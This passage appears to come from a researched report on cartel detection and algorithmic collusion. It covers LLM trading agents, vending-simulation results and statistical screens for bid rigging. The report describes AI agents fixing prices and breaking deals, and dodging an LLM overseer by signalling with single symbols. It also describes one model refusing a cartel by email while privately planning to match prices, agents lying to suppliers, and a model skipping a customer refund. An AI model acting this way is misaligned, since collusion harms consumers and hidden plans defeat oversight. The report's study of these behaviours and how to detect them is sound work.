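For human sellers, the chance to talk made the largest difference. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, let LLM sellers talk to each other in a market where the buyers were also LLM agents. Five sellers could each supply a unit of metal for $80, and five buyers each valued a unit at $100. Every agent could trade one unit in each of 30 rounds. Sellers posted asking prices and buyers posted bids. Whenever a bid reached an asking price, a trade took place at the price halfway between them. In the basic version, each seller could also send the other sellers one message per round.

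The sellers used the messages to collude, although the prompt did not suggest it. They kept their asking prices above $90 and moved them closer together over time, whereas sellers without messages were no longer asking more than $90 after the first ten rounds. Another language model, which did not see the messages, rated the sellers' private planning for signs of coordination and also found more coordination when messages were available.

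| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages got a higher price per lot but earned less in total. Dividing profit by margin suggests that they sold about 43 of 150 possible lots, compared with roughly 80 for sellers without messages. Buyers here could hold out for a better offer, and many did, whereas the simulated buyers in the two-seller market respond to prices by a fixed formula. The drop in profit is uncertain because there were only ten sessions of each kind, and the 95% interval for profit is $381 to $521 with messages and $385 to $919 without.

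Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' valuation. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand, so a price of $96 could come from either hard bargaining or collusion. The shared plans and converging asks are better evidence of a cartel than the price level.

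The same caution applies to the effect of pressure. In that condition, each seller received a message from the chief executive saying that management was tracking its average trade price and would decommission any seller with poor margins. An agent that follows such an instruction will refuse to sell cheaply whether or not it has partners to collude with. The message also instructs sellers to focus on price rather than total profit, and their results are consistent with that.

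The overseer was another language model that read the sellers' messages. The sellers knew about it, and if it judged a message to be highly collusive, all sellers were limited to five characters per message. Some kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow for a lower price. Prices were still lower than in the basic version, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the shorter messages. When the sellers faced both the overseer and the chief executive, they priced almost exactly as they did under pressure from the chief executive alone.

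Sellers based on GPT-4.1 coordinated more than sellers based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were more willing to lower their asks to get a trade. The average trade price was $91.44 for the GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 for the Claude sellers. A group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers traded at an average of $89.37 and made the highest total profit of the three groups, $638, although the intervals for these figures also overlap. Mixing models thus lowered the price slightly compared with GPT-4.1 alone without reducing the sellers' total profit, probably because they sold more.

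### Vending machines in competition

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, gives its agents much more freedom. In its Vending-Bench simulation, each agent gets $500 to start a vending business and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and handle refunds. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Nobody tells the agents to form a cartel or forbids them from forming one.

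| Results published in 2026 | Competing models | What they did about price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Opus 4.6 formed a cartel |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July and August | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three made agreements and broke some of them |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None colluded |

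The February cartel, which Futurism reported, fixed the price of bottled water at three dollars, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

In the June results, from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena runs and finished behind both of its competitors. Because five runs are few, the company ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After adjusting for the number of emails, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

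In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", so ignorance of the rules does not explain the behaviour. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which the model rejected a cartel by email while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Someone reading only the emails would have seen a refusal. The plan is closer to tacit collusion than to an explicit agreement.

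The next group of models readily made agreements but often broke them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they wrote to each other under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced its margin on each bottle by less than 2% and made its machine the cheapest at the location, like the filling station that drops its price from 1.50 to 1.49.

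TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 recognised that coordinating prices raised a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later coordinated anyway. It proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Members of these cartels had the same incentive to cheat as the lysine producers, but no auditors, quotas or compensation to restrain them.

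Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. All three still lied to suppliers, for example by inventing quotes from competitors, so their restraint on prices did not reflect general honesty. This restraint did not obviously reduce their profits. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5, but only in solo runs, where there is nobody to collude with.

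In those four games, competition left the three models with 12% to 27% less at the end of the year than they had earned on average when each ran a machine alone. The accounts of the earlier games give no comparable figure for what the agents would have earned without their cartels, so nobody can calculate a profit index or an overcharge from them.

The line-up also changed between sets of games, which makes it hard to compare models. An agent can accept a cartel only if another proposes one, and Opus 5.5 never met Fable 5 or Opus 5. Some agents also knew that they were in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated, and a model that thinks this way might treat real customers better. The agents are also not expert traders. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the best average result in the solo version by September was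 $15,515, while Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

Even so, the games show that some commercial models will propose a price cartel when told only to make money and given a way to write to competitors. Results also changed between models, so a firm has little reason to rely on an old test. Fable 5 returned to proposing cartels after Opus 4.8 had only accepted them, and Opus 5.5 refused them less than two months after the reports on Opus 5.

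## Finding cartels in price and bid data

A competition authority usually has only prices and bids when it decides whether to investigate, whereas Andon Labs could read every email its vending agents sent. The authority can use a *screen*, a statistical test that flags patterns typical of collusion. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) distinguishes structural screens, which identify markets where a cartel could easily form, from behavioural screens, which detect signs that one has formed. Most of the recent research is on behavioural screens.

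A behavioural screen compares what firms did with an estimate of what they would have done as competitors. The estimate may come from the same firms in another period, from a similar market elsewhere, or from a model of costs. It can be wrong, and competing firms can then look like a cartel. Rising costs can make them raise prices together, and full order books can make them appear to take turns winning contracts. A drop in demand can bring prices down as suddenly as the collapse of a cartel.

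### Two screens worked by hand

Suppose four builders bid for each of two road contracts, and the lowest bid wins.

| | Bids | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tender | 100, 104, 109, 115 | 6.1% | 0.7 |
| Second tender | 100, 108, 108.5, 109 | 4.0% | 16 |

The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean, which is 6.5/107 in the first tender. The *relative distance* is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids, which is 4/5.5 in the first tender and 8/0.5 in the second. The second tender looks more suspicious on both measures because its bids are closer together overall and its losing bids are tightly grouped well above the winning bid.

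Cover bids can easily produce this pattern. The CMA fined ten British demolition firms in a case where one firm had sent a rival its pricing document with the instruction to "go some 8% to 10% above this" and had told another rival to go 10% to 12% above. Bidders who follow such instructions end up in a narrow band above the winner, whatever their own costs.

Rigged and competitive tenders are harder to tell apart in real data. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, report these measures for several Swiss road-building cartels. In a market where every bidder belonged to the cartel, the average coefficient of variation was 3.4% in rigged tenders and 9.1% in competitive ones. In another market, where outsiders submitted 7% of the bids in rigged tenders, the medians were 4.6% for rigged tenders and 6.5% for competitive ones, and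 a quarter of the competitive tenders were below 4.7%. The median relative distance there was 0.63 with the cartel and 0.57 without it. A coefficient of variation of 4.0%, as in the second invented tender, would not be unusual among honest bidders in that market.

### Prices and bids that do not follow costs

Screens for ordinary markets use prices over time. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues proposed a variance screen in 2006, based on the idea that colluding firms' prices move less than competing firms' prices. Cartel members have to agree on each new price, so they may keep the old one when costs change. But steady costs or long contracts also keep prices steady. Some coordinated prices also move a lot, such as Perth's petrol prices, whose weekly cycle would have been missed by a search for unusually steady prices.

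Other screens test for a *structural break*, a sudden change in how prices behave that could mark the start or end of a cartel. Suppose the price of a steel product jumps from 100 to 115 after the price of steel rises by 20%, and in the past a 10% rise in steel has added 4% to the product's price. Steel would account for an increase of 8, and an investigator would look for the cause of the other 7. It might be a cartel, a new tariff or the closure of a rival's plant. Comparing prices with those in a similar market elsewhere helps to rule out causes that affect both markets.

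Brazil's competition authority, CADE, combined several such signs when it had more complaints about filling stations than it could investigate. It treated a cartel as likely in a city where retail margins were rising, stations' prices were closer together when margins were high, and margins moved differently from those in the rest of the state.

In tenders, investigators can also study the losing bids. In 1993, Robert Porter and Douglas Zona developed a test of whether these bids follow the bidders' costs. Suppose three losing builders have depots 10, 30 and 60 km from a site, and distance is the main difference in their costs. If all three were trying to win, their bids should usually rise with distance. In a ring, the losers submit cover bids, which only have to lose, so the builder 60 km away may well bid less than the one 10 km away.

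In 2003, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed a test for links between firms' bids. The researcher first estimates how a firm's bids depend on known facts, such as its distance from the site and current workload, and then compares the parts of the bids that these facts don't explain. If two firms prepare their bids separately, the unexplained parts should be unrelated. If firm A tends to bid more than predicted whenever firm B does, they may be coordinating, or they may both know something that the researcher doesn't, such as that the site is on hard rock. Tests like these work best when there are competitive bidders for comparison, and there are few of those when a ring includes nearly every firm in the market.

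### Patterns that competition cannot explain

Chassang and Kawai note that the results of most screens often fail to justify an investigation, because competition could also produce the patterns they flag. With colleagues, they have developed tests meant to rule out competitive explanations. Their paper *Data Driven Regulation* defines a "safe test" as one that competitive bidders are certain to pass, though colluding bidders may pass it too.

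One of the new tests uses repeat bidding in Japanese public works auctions. The buyer sets a secret maximum price, and if every bid is above it, the same firms bid again. If the two lowest bids in the first round are 100.0 and 100.1 and the firms are competing, either firm could easily be the lowest in the second round. In data from 2003 to 2005, the lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the first round was almost a tie. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time. A cost advantage large enough to keep one firm ahead would also have kept its rivals from nearly tying with it in the first round. The simplest explanation is that the firms had chosen the winner in advance and did not care about the order of the losers.

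*Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) applied this idea to about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion. It identified more than 1,000 firms whose bidding was inconsistent with competition. Those firms won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total, though they didn't necessarily rig every one.

Another test checks whether close losing bids are unusually rare. Suppose a builder with costs of 90 keeps winning contracts at 100 while the next bid is usually around 108. It could bid 105, win the same contracts and earn 15 on each instead of 10. Any single gap could be luck, but a competitive builder that saw such gaps regularly would raise its bids until some rivals came close. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found that most losing bids in Japan were within a few per cent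 of the winning bid, but hardly any almost tied with it. A ring has reason to leave such a gap, so that a cover bid doesn't win by accident. The paper shows that extreme forms of the pattern are inconsistent with competition whatever the bidders know about each other, and calculates how many auctions must have been uncompetitive to produce it.

The third test distinguishes collusive rotation and incumbency from the same patterns under competition. *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2019) compares bidders that barely won with bidders that barely lost. Under competition, an incumbent with lower costs may win most auctions, but it should lose about as many near-ties as it wins, because a tiny difference in bids decides them.

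The Ohio school milk auctions can be used to check the test, because the dairies around Cincinnati are known to have colluded to protect incumbents. Outside Cincinnati, incumbents won most of the auctions that weren't close, but they made up roughly half of the near-winners and nearly as large a share of the near-losers. Around Cincinnati, they made up at least three-quarters of the near-winners and only about a fifth of the near-losers. The test flagged only the dairies that had colluded.

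Japanese repair and maintenance contracts fail the same test, since incumbents are much more common among near-winners than among near-losers. For public works in general, the researchers looked at how many contracts each firm had won in the previous 90 days. Relative to each firm's usual level, near-winners had won fewer than near-losers, as would happen if firms were taking turns.

A ring can pass these tests if it picks winners by a rule the researcher has not thought to check. A ring that keeps its cover bids far from the winning bid also leaves few near-ties to compare, although the test for missing close bids may then detect it. Failing a test is evidence that the firms were not competing, but it doesn't establish a crime, because tacit collusion could explain the lack of competition as well as an explicit agreement could.

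### Training a model on known cartels

A machine learning model learns which combinations of signs distinguish rigged contracts from competitive ones, using examples that researchers have labelled, whereas the tests above start from a theory of how rings behave. In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues trained models on contracts won by members of 73 proven cartels in seven European countries. They labelled a contract as rigged if the firm won it while its cartel was active (6,548 contracts) and as competitive if the firm won it afterwards (9,068). Some labels must be wrong, because court records rarely identify every rigged contract.

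Losing bids were missing from most of the countries' data, so the models could not use screens like the coefficient of variation. They used indicators such as the number of bidders, how many different buyers and product markets a firm served, and whether the winner used subcontractors. Both very few and very many bids pointed to a cartel, probably because some rings hold back bids while others submit many cover bids. A rule that flags only tenders with few bids would miss the second kind of ring.

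| What the model had to classify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contracts from a single cartel, after training on that cartel | up to 97% |
| New contracts from the 73 cartels | 84% |
| Contracts from cartels not used in training | about 72% |
| Contracts from a country not used in training | 69–71% |

Labeling every contract competitive would be right 58% of the time, because 58% of the contracts in the data are competitive. The third row is closest to an authority's task of finding cartels it doesn't know about. There the models wrongly flagged 35% to 43% of competitive contracts. The high accuracy in the first row, which is typical of earlier studies, is a poor guide to how well a model would find a new cartel.

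Results also depend on how similar the markets are. Hermstrüwer and Imhof trained models on nearly 30,000 bids from known cases, leaving out one jurisdiction at a time and testing them on the one left out. The models correctly classified nearly 90% of Finnish bids and more than 75% of Swedish and Swiss bids. Accuracy in Finland was 76% when the models used only the bids within each tender. Following each firm across many tenders improved accuracy because firms that collude tend to do so repeatedly.

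Such models can misclassify bids when local conditions differ from those in their training data. Japanese tenders set upper and lower limits on bids, which narrows the spread of competitive bids and makes them look like rigged bids from elsewhere. Bids for Brazilian oil projects vary so much that models trained on road-building bids classified collusion as competition.

Imhof and colleagues gave their model information about related tenders. They treated each tender as a point in a network and linked it to others with similar bidders. If A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in another, the tenders share three of the five firms involved, so their similarity is 0.6. The link is weaker if the tenders were far apart in time. The model classifies each tender using its own bid patterns and those of the tenders linked to it, so one odd result matters less.

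Across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, the network model averaged 91% accuracy, compared with 76% for a method that treated each tender separately. But the 91% came from the best of many settings, whose averages ranged from 79% to 91%. The task was also easier than finding cartels in a new country, because the model classified tenders from each Swiss market after training on the other three. When the researchers added one market each from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, accuracy in those markets was 69% to 73%, close to what Fazekas and colleagues found for unfamiliar countries.

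The network model failed on the Ohio school milk data, flagging 22% of the rigged tenders and 27% of the competitive ones. Few dairies bid in each tender, and the ring worked partly by keeping bidders away, which leaves little evidence in the spread of the remaining bids. Comparing near-winners with near-losers did detect the ring, because that test depends on who won rather than on how far apart the bids were. An authority that relies on only one type of screen will therefore miss some kinds of cartel.

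### Why most flags can be wrong

A screen that classifies most tenders correctly can still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose that 5% of tenders are rigged, and that a screen classifies 80% of rigged tenders and 80% of competitive ones correctly. Of 1,000 tenders, 50 are rigged and 950 are competitive. The screen flags 40 of the rigged tenders and 190 of the competitive ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged tenders, or 17%, are rigged.

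| Tenders that are rigged | Rigged tenders flagged | Competitive tenders flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 2% | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 80% | 6% | 41% |

The first row has the same share of rigged contracts as the data from the 73 cartels. In a test on such data, 80% of the best model's flags were right. With the same error rates but only 5% of contracts rigged, about a quarter of its flags would be right. The 2% and 5% figures are the CMA's assumptions for British public purchasing. The last row uses the rate at which the network model flagged road contracts in California, where no court has found a cartel. Reducing false alarms there would increase the share of flags that are right much more than catching a few more cartels would.

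The same problem affects estimates of how common bid rigging is. Fazekas and colleagues applied their model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that about a third went to firms engaged in potentially collusive behaviour. The CMA cites this as evidence of how widespread bid rigging may be. But the model gave contracts an average 44% probability of having been rigged, close to the 42% share of rigged contracts in its training data. A model trained on a sample with fewer rigged contracts would probably have produced lower estimates. The scores can help an authority decide where to look first, but they don't measure how much bid rigging there is.

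Authorities can improve the odds that a flagged group is a ring by waiting for repeated flags. If the screen's mistakes were unrelated from one tender to the next, a group of firms flagged in two tenders out of two would have a 46% chance of being a ring, rising to 77% after three out of three. Repeated flags are weaker evidence than this in practice, because the mistakes are related. If a group of honest firms submits similar bids because they all buy asphalt from the same plant, the screen will flag them every time.

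### From a flag to a case

The Swiss competition authority, COMCO, applied two simple screens, the coefficient of variation and the relative distance, to road-building tenders in the See-Gaster region, but the results were inconclusive. Officials suspected that only some of the firms were colluding, and only on some contracts. They picked out the suspicious tenders, looked for firms that often bid together in them, and checked whether those firms worked in the same area and took turns winning. Based on this analysis, COMCO opened an investigation in 2013, and in 2016 it fined eight firms a total of about 5 million francs. According to the OECD, this was the first time that a statistical analysis had led to a case.

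In other cases, authorities used a screen after something else had raised suspicion. The CMA credits Cérebro, a screening tool used by CADE, with an investigation of 14 companies that bid for public firefighting contracts. But in what appears to be the same case, the OECD reports that a public buyer first noticed two bidders using the same email address. CADE then screened the firms' other tenders and persuaded a judge to allow raids, which in Brazil usually requires a confession from a cartel member. The raids found evidence that the firms had exchanged sensitive information.

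Interest in screens has grown partly because fewer cartel members are confessing in return for leniency. Authorities have had mixed results:

| Country | Tool | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | BRIAS, since 2006 | Flagged too many tenders to choose between; after improvements, 13 of its 16 cases up to 2021 came in 2018 or later |
| Britain | Screening for Cartels, 2017 to 2020 | Withdrawn; each buyer ran it on its own tenders, so the CMA could not use the results to improve it |
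| Britain | BRIT, in pilots | Has produced leads in trials with government departments |
| Spain | BRAVA | Reported success rate of at least 90%; has helped uncover bid rigging |
| Denmark | Bid Viewer | Shared with the Spanish and Swedish authorities |

If BRAVA's 90% accuracy applied equally to rigged and competitive tenders, and 5% of tenders were rigged, about two-thirds of the tenders it flagged would be competitive. Pachnou and Westrik, in *Developments in Cartel Screening*, list cases that relied on screens in Brazil, Italy, Korea, Mexico and Switzerland, but note that successes are better known than failures. Authorities rarely base a decision on a screen alone. They use screens to choose whom to investigate and then look for direct evidence.

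Missing data is often the main obstacle. Britain publishes who won each contract but does not collect losing bids centrally, so nobody can calculate even the coefficient of variation across the whole public sector. Portugal and Korea already collect losing bids in national systems, and Germany and Ireland are preparing laws to give their authorities access to procurement data. Some private buyers have an advantage because they keep every bid they receive. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, screens its supply markets for conditions that favour cartels and has also planned to screen bids.

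### How cartels can adapt

A ring that knows about the simplest screens can easily avoid them. If the builders in the second invented tender had submitted cover bids of 104, 109 and 115, their bids would have matched those in the first tender, and the winner would still have charged 100. Passing the near-winner test is harder, because the ring would have to arrange near-ties so that incumbents were as common among the losers as among the winners, and keep track of this over many contracts. The extra planning might require more meetings and messages, which could give investigators more evidence.

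Firms do seem to adapt. In another study, Kawai and Nakabayashi found that firms changed how they bid after an "information disclosure intervention". If the firms had started to compete, prices should have fallen or the quality of their proposals should have improved, but neither changed significantly. Fewer firms submitted valid bids, and the researchers concluded that the firms were still colluding and hiding the evidence.

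Some authorities therefore keep their methods secret, while others publicise their screens, hoping to frighten cartels into stopping or confessing. Fazekas and colleagues expect models to become less accurate as firms adapt, and recommend retraining them regularly on new cases. But those cases come only from cartels that authorities have caught, so the training data may never include what the most careful cartels do differently.

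## Testing whether an algorithm is colluding

An investigator with a working copy of a firm's pricing software can go beyond screens by testing how the software responds to a price cut that never happened in the market. Tran and Yu built an audit on this idea because prices and profits alone do not show that response.

In one experiment, two pairs of language-model sellers settled on a price of 2.00 for a product that cost 1.00 to supply. Both pairs had a profit index of 0.96. In the first pair, neither seller reacted when the other cut its price, so either could have earned more by undercutting. In the second, each seller matched a 10% cut in full, and the seller that cut first lost money. Only the second pair was enforcing its high price, but an investigator could not have distinguished the pairs by their price records.

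### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

The auditor pauses a running market and copies everything in it, including each agent's price history and notes and the random numbers that will affect its next choices. In the copy, the auditor forces one seller to charge less for a single period. Both versions then continue for several periods. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the auditor forces one down to 1.63. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut, a response of 1.00 per unit of price cut.

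A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, but using the same random numbers in both versions of a market removes most of that variation. When Tran and Yu copied a market without forcing any change, the two versions agreed in 94% to 98% of calls to a model the researchers ran themselves. With a model on OpenAI's servers, the versions agreed in only 23% to 45% of calls. This lower agreement makes the results noisier but does not bias them.

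To test for collusion, Tran and Yu check whether a rival responds to a price cut by more than the 0.29 to 0.44 per unit expected of a seller interested only in current profit, and whether the cut is unprofitable. An unprofitable cut is weak evidence of collusion by itself, because a seller already at the competitive price loses money by cutting its price, however its rival responds. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), roughly 41% of test deviations were unprofitable early in training, when prices were still close to competitive.

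The audit also uses *placebos*, agents that have no reason to collude, such as a model told that only this period's profit counts. If a placebo charges the same high price as the ordinary agent, the threat of punishment is probably not what keeps the ordinary agent's price high.

Another test is to multiply every price and cost by ten. A seller that understands its market should scale its own price to match. The model that learned a fixed markup by training against itself still charged only 0.50 above cost when the cost was 10.00, although the competitive price was 14.73.

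Finally, Tran and Yu tested the audit on agents they had instructed to punish. One model, told to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut by charging the competitive price for a period, responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money. The audit worked less well on instructed traders who could see only the total of all orders. Random orders from other investors often set off their punishments, and the forced deviation produced no clear response. The audit can therefore miss real punishment in a noisy market.

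### Which agents enforce high prices

In the table, each agent competes with a copy of itself, except for the Q-learners, which are separately trained pairs. The trained models are versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, and each row shows the first training run of its kind. The last column gives the seller's total gain from the cut, where 1.00 is one period's competitive profit.

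| Agent | Profit index | Rival's response per unit of cut | Gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.86 | 1.3 | −0.87 |
| Trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Trained against a rival that undercut it | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted only | 0.18 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 0.27 | 1.01 | −0.49 (uncertain) |

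The model in the third row learned to keep its price high because its rival would copy any cut one period later. That rival never cut first, so the model did not learn to respond to cuts in a way that would deter them.

The rival in the fourth row normally charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. The model learned to copy the rival's last price. This was profitable because the rival had often raised its price again by then, so the model undercut it. When two copies of the model met, the same copying punished price cuts, although nobody had trained them to enforce a cartel. Competing firms that buy the same model could end up punishing each other's price cuts in the same way.

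A short price war would have stopped the rival's cuts for ten periods and earned the model more than matching them. But the model rarely started one, with only 5 to 23 price wars in about 40,000 responses to a cut in each of nine training runs. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned to start them in all four runs, though in three of those runs it did so mostly in situations similar to those where price wars had been forced.

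The enforcement was also weak. The copies charged more than the monopoly price of 1.925, so a price cut of up to 5% raised a seller's profit even when the other seller matched it, while a cut of 20% lost money. An auditor who tested only one size of cut could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Only four of the nine training runs produced copies that enforced a high price, two of them narrowly, so the true share of runs that do so could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

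Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. Most of the others followed rules that took little account of their rival or the market. For example, the tenfold change of currency moved Phi-4's price from 85% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price to slightly below the competitive price. Qwen3-32B responded to a price cut more strongly than a seller interested only in current profit would, but it also did so in the placebo test.

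A placebo also casts doubt on Fish and colleagues' use of GPT-4's weight of 0.103 on its rival's last price as evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b to care only about current profit, which gave it no reason to punish, and its weight was still 0.21, so such a weight is not evidence of punishment.

GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full, and one of its written plans was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. The models that Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model they audited in the pricing game, so the results are weak evidence of how other companies' leading models would behave.

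### What a single cut can miss

A seller that loses from a one-period price cut might still gain from a longer or more complicated plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, then stopped the learning and examined the resulting strategies. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs. But a seller that knew its rival's strategy and could choose any sequence of prices would have earned 17.5% more, on average, than by carrying on as before. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, the gain was 10.4%.

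Calvano and colleagues found that both sellers were already playing their best response in about half of the main sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the calculation behind this result as considering only one price change at a time.

Prices returned to their old pattern after almost any disturbance, so the return is weak evidence of deliberate punishment and forgiveness. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the sellers ended up in the same pattern from all 225 possible starting points. Even randomly generated strategies returned to their earlier prices in 70% of tests, compared with 99% for trained ones.

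Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms never try the profitable deviations. Only one of their 1,024 pairs of algorithms met the theoretical condition that no deviation is profitable. Real cartels would often fail this condition too. The lysine producers hid sales from each other and still largely kept to their quotas, so a punishment that deters only obvious price cuts may be enough to keep prices high.

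An auditor can calculate the exact best deviation against a rival whose strategy is a table with 225 rows. But a language model can respond differently to every possible history, so the auditor can only try price cuts of various sizes and durations.

### Measuring regret from a price record

Another type of test measures a seller's *regret* from its own records, without a copy of the market. Regret is how much more the seller would have earned per period by charging other prices, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. In the two-seller market, a seller that charges the monopoly price of 1.925 earns 0.337 but could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66, so its regret is about 0.074. Regret is zero at the competitive price.

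Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose treating a seller as non-collusive if its regret approaches zero as it learns. A seller that keeps its price at 1.925 for fear of a price war would fail this test, because the test ignores how rivals would react to a price cut. Both pairs of language models that charged 2.00 would also fail, with the same regret of about 0.10, so the test cannot establish whether any seller is enforcing the price.

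The simplest version, *external regret*, compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. A seller with private information can collude and still earn more than that price would have. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, each buyer's value for each of two products is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and seller 1's unit cost is 0.10. The sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, but they collude at 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value neither product above 0.50, and charges them 0.30.

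| Seller 1's prices | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.66 to the rest (actual) | 0.178 |
| 0.52 to everyone (the best single price) | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.52 to the rest | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned more than seller 1 did, so seller 1 passes the simple test. A stricter test, *calibrated regret*, finds the best replacement for each price separately. Seller 1 fails it because replacing 0.66 with 0.52 would have earned another 0.019 per buyer. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that sellers can defeat the simple test even without private information.

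The auditor needs the seller's prices, its sales and the probability with which the algorithm chose each price. If the algorithm had a 5% chance of choosing 1.66 in each period, the auditor multiplies the sales from the periods when it chose 1.66 by 20 to estimate how much the seller would have sold by charging that price in every period. For a price the seller never tried, the 2025 version assumes that sales would have been as high as at the next lower price it did try. If the seller tried no lower price, it assumes that every buyer would have bought. Sellers therefore have to experiment with prices to pass, and one that charged the competitive price of 1.473 in every period would fail.

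The test may also need a lot of data. With ten possible prices up to 1.00, a regret threshold of 0.01 and each price used at least 5% of the time, guaranteeing 95% reliability takes about 7 billion periods, according to the formula in the 2025 paper. This is a worst-case figure, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, no seller could gain by changing its prices, given what can be inferred about the market from those prices. An authority has to test every seller in the market, because one seller can pass even when prices are not competitive. In the earlier example based on *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, seller 1 learned to charge just under 2.00 against a rival that set its prices at random. Seller 1 would pass the test, because no other price would have earned it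 noticeably more. The rival earned 0.37 per period and would fail, because it could have earned almost 1.00 by always charging slightly less than seller 1.

A seller can also pass if the authority does not know its costs, because the test only requires its estimated regret to be low enough at some cost within a plausible range. In a simulation in the 2025 paper, two Q-learners with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The seller with a cost of 0.10 had an estimated regret of 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail if the authority knew its cost but pass if the authority considered 0.30 plausible.

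Modest overcharging is much easier to attribute to high costs than monopoly pricing is. In the standard two-seller market, if both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, a seller would have no regret only if its unit cost were 1.53 instead of the true 1.00. If both charge 1.60, a cost of 1.14 is enough. Even at the true cost, regret at 1.60 is only 0.005, although the profit index is already 0.43.

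Failing the test does not prove collusion, because a seller that prices badly also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues respond that good algorithms are widely available, so requiring firms to use one is reasonable. Their response does not address the weekly seller in the earlier example, which does best by charging 1.64 because its rival's hourly software follows its price upwards. The test would penalise this seller for correctly predicting its rival's behaviour. Its regret is about 0.017, because it would have earned more at 1.50 if the software had not reacted.

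### Reading the agents' reasoning

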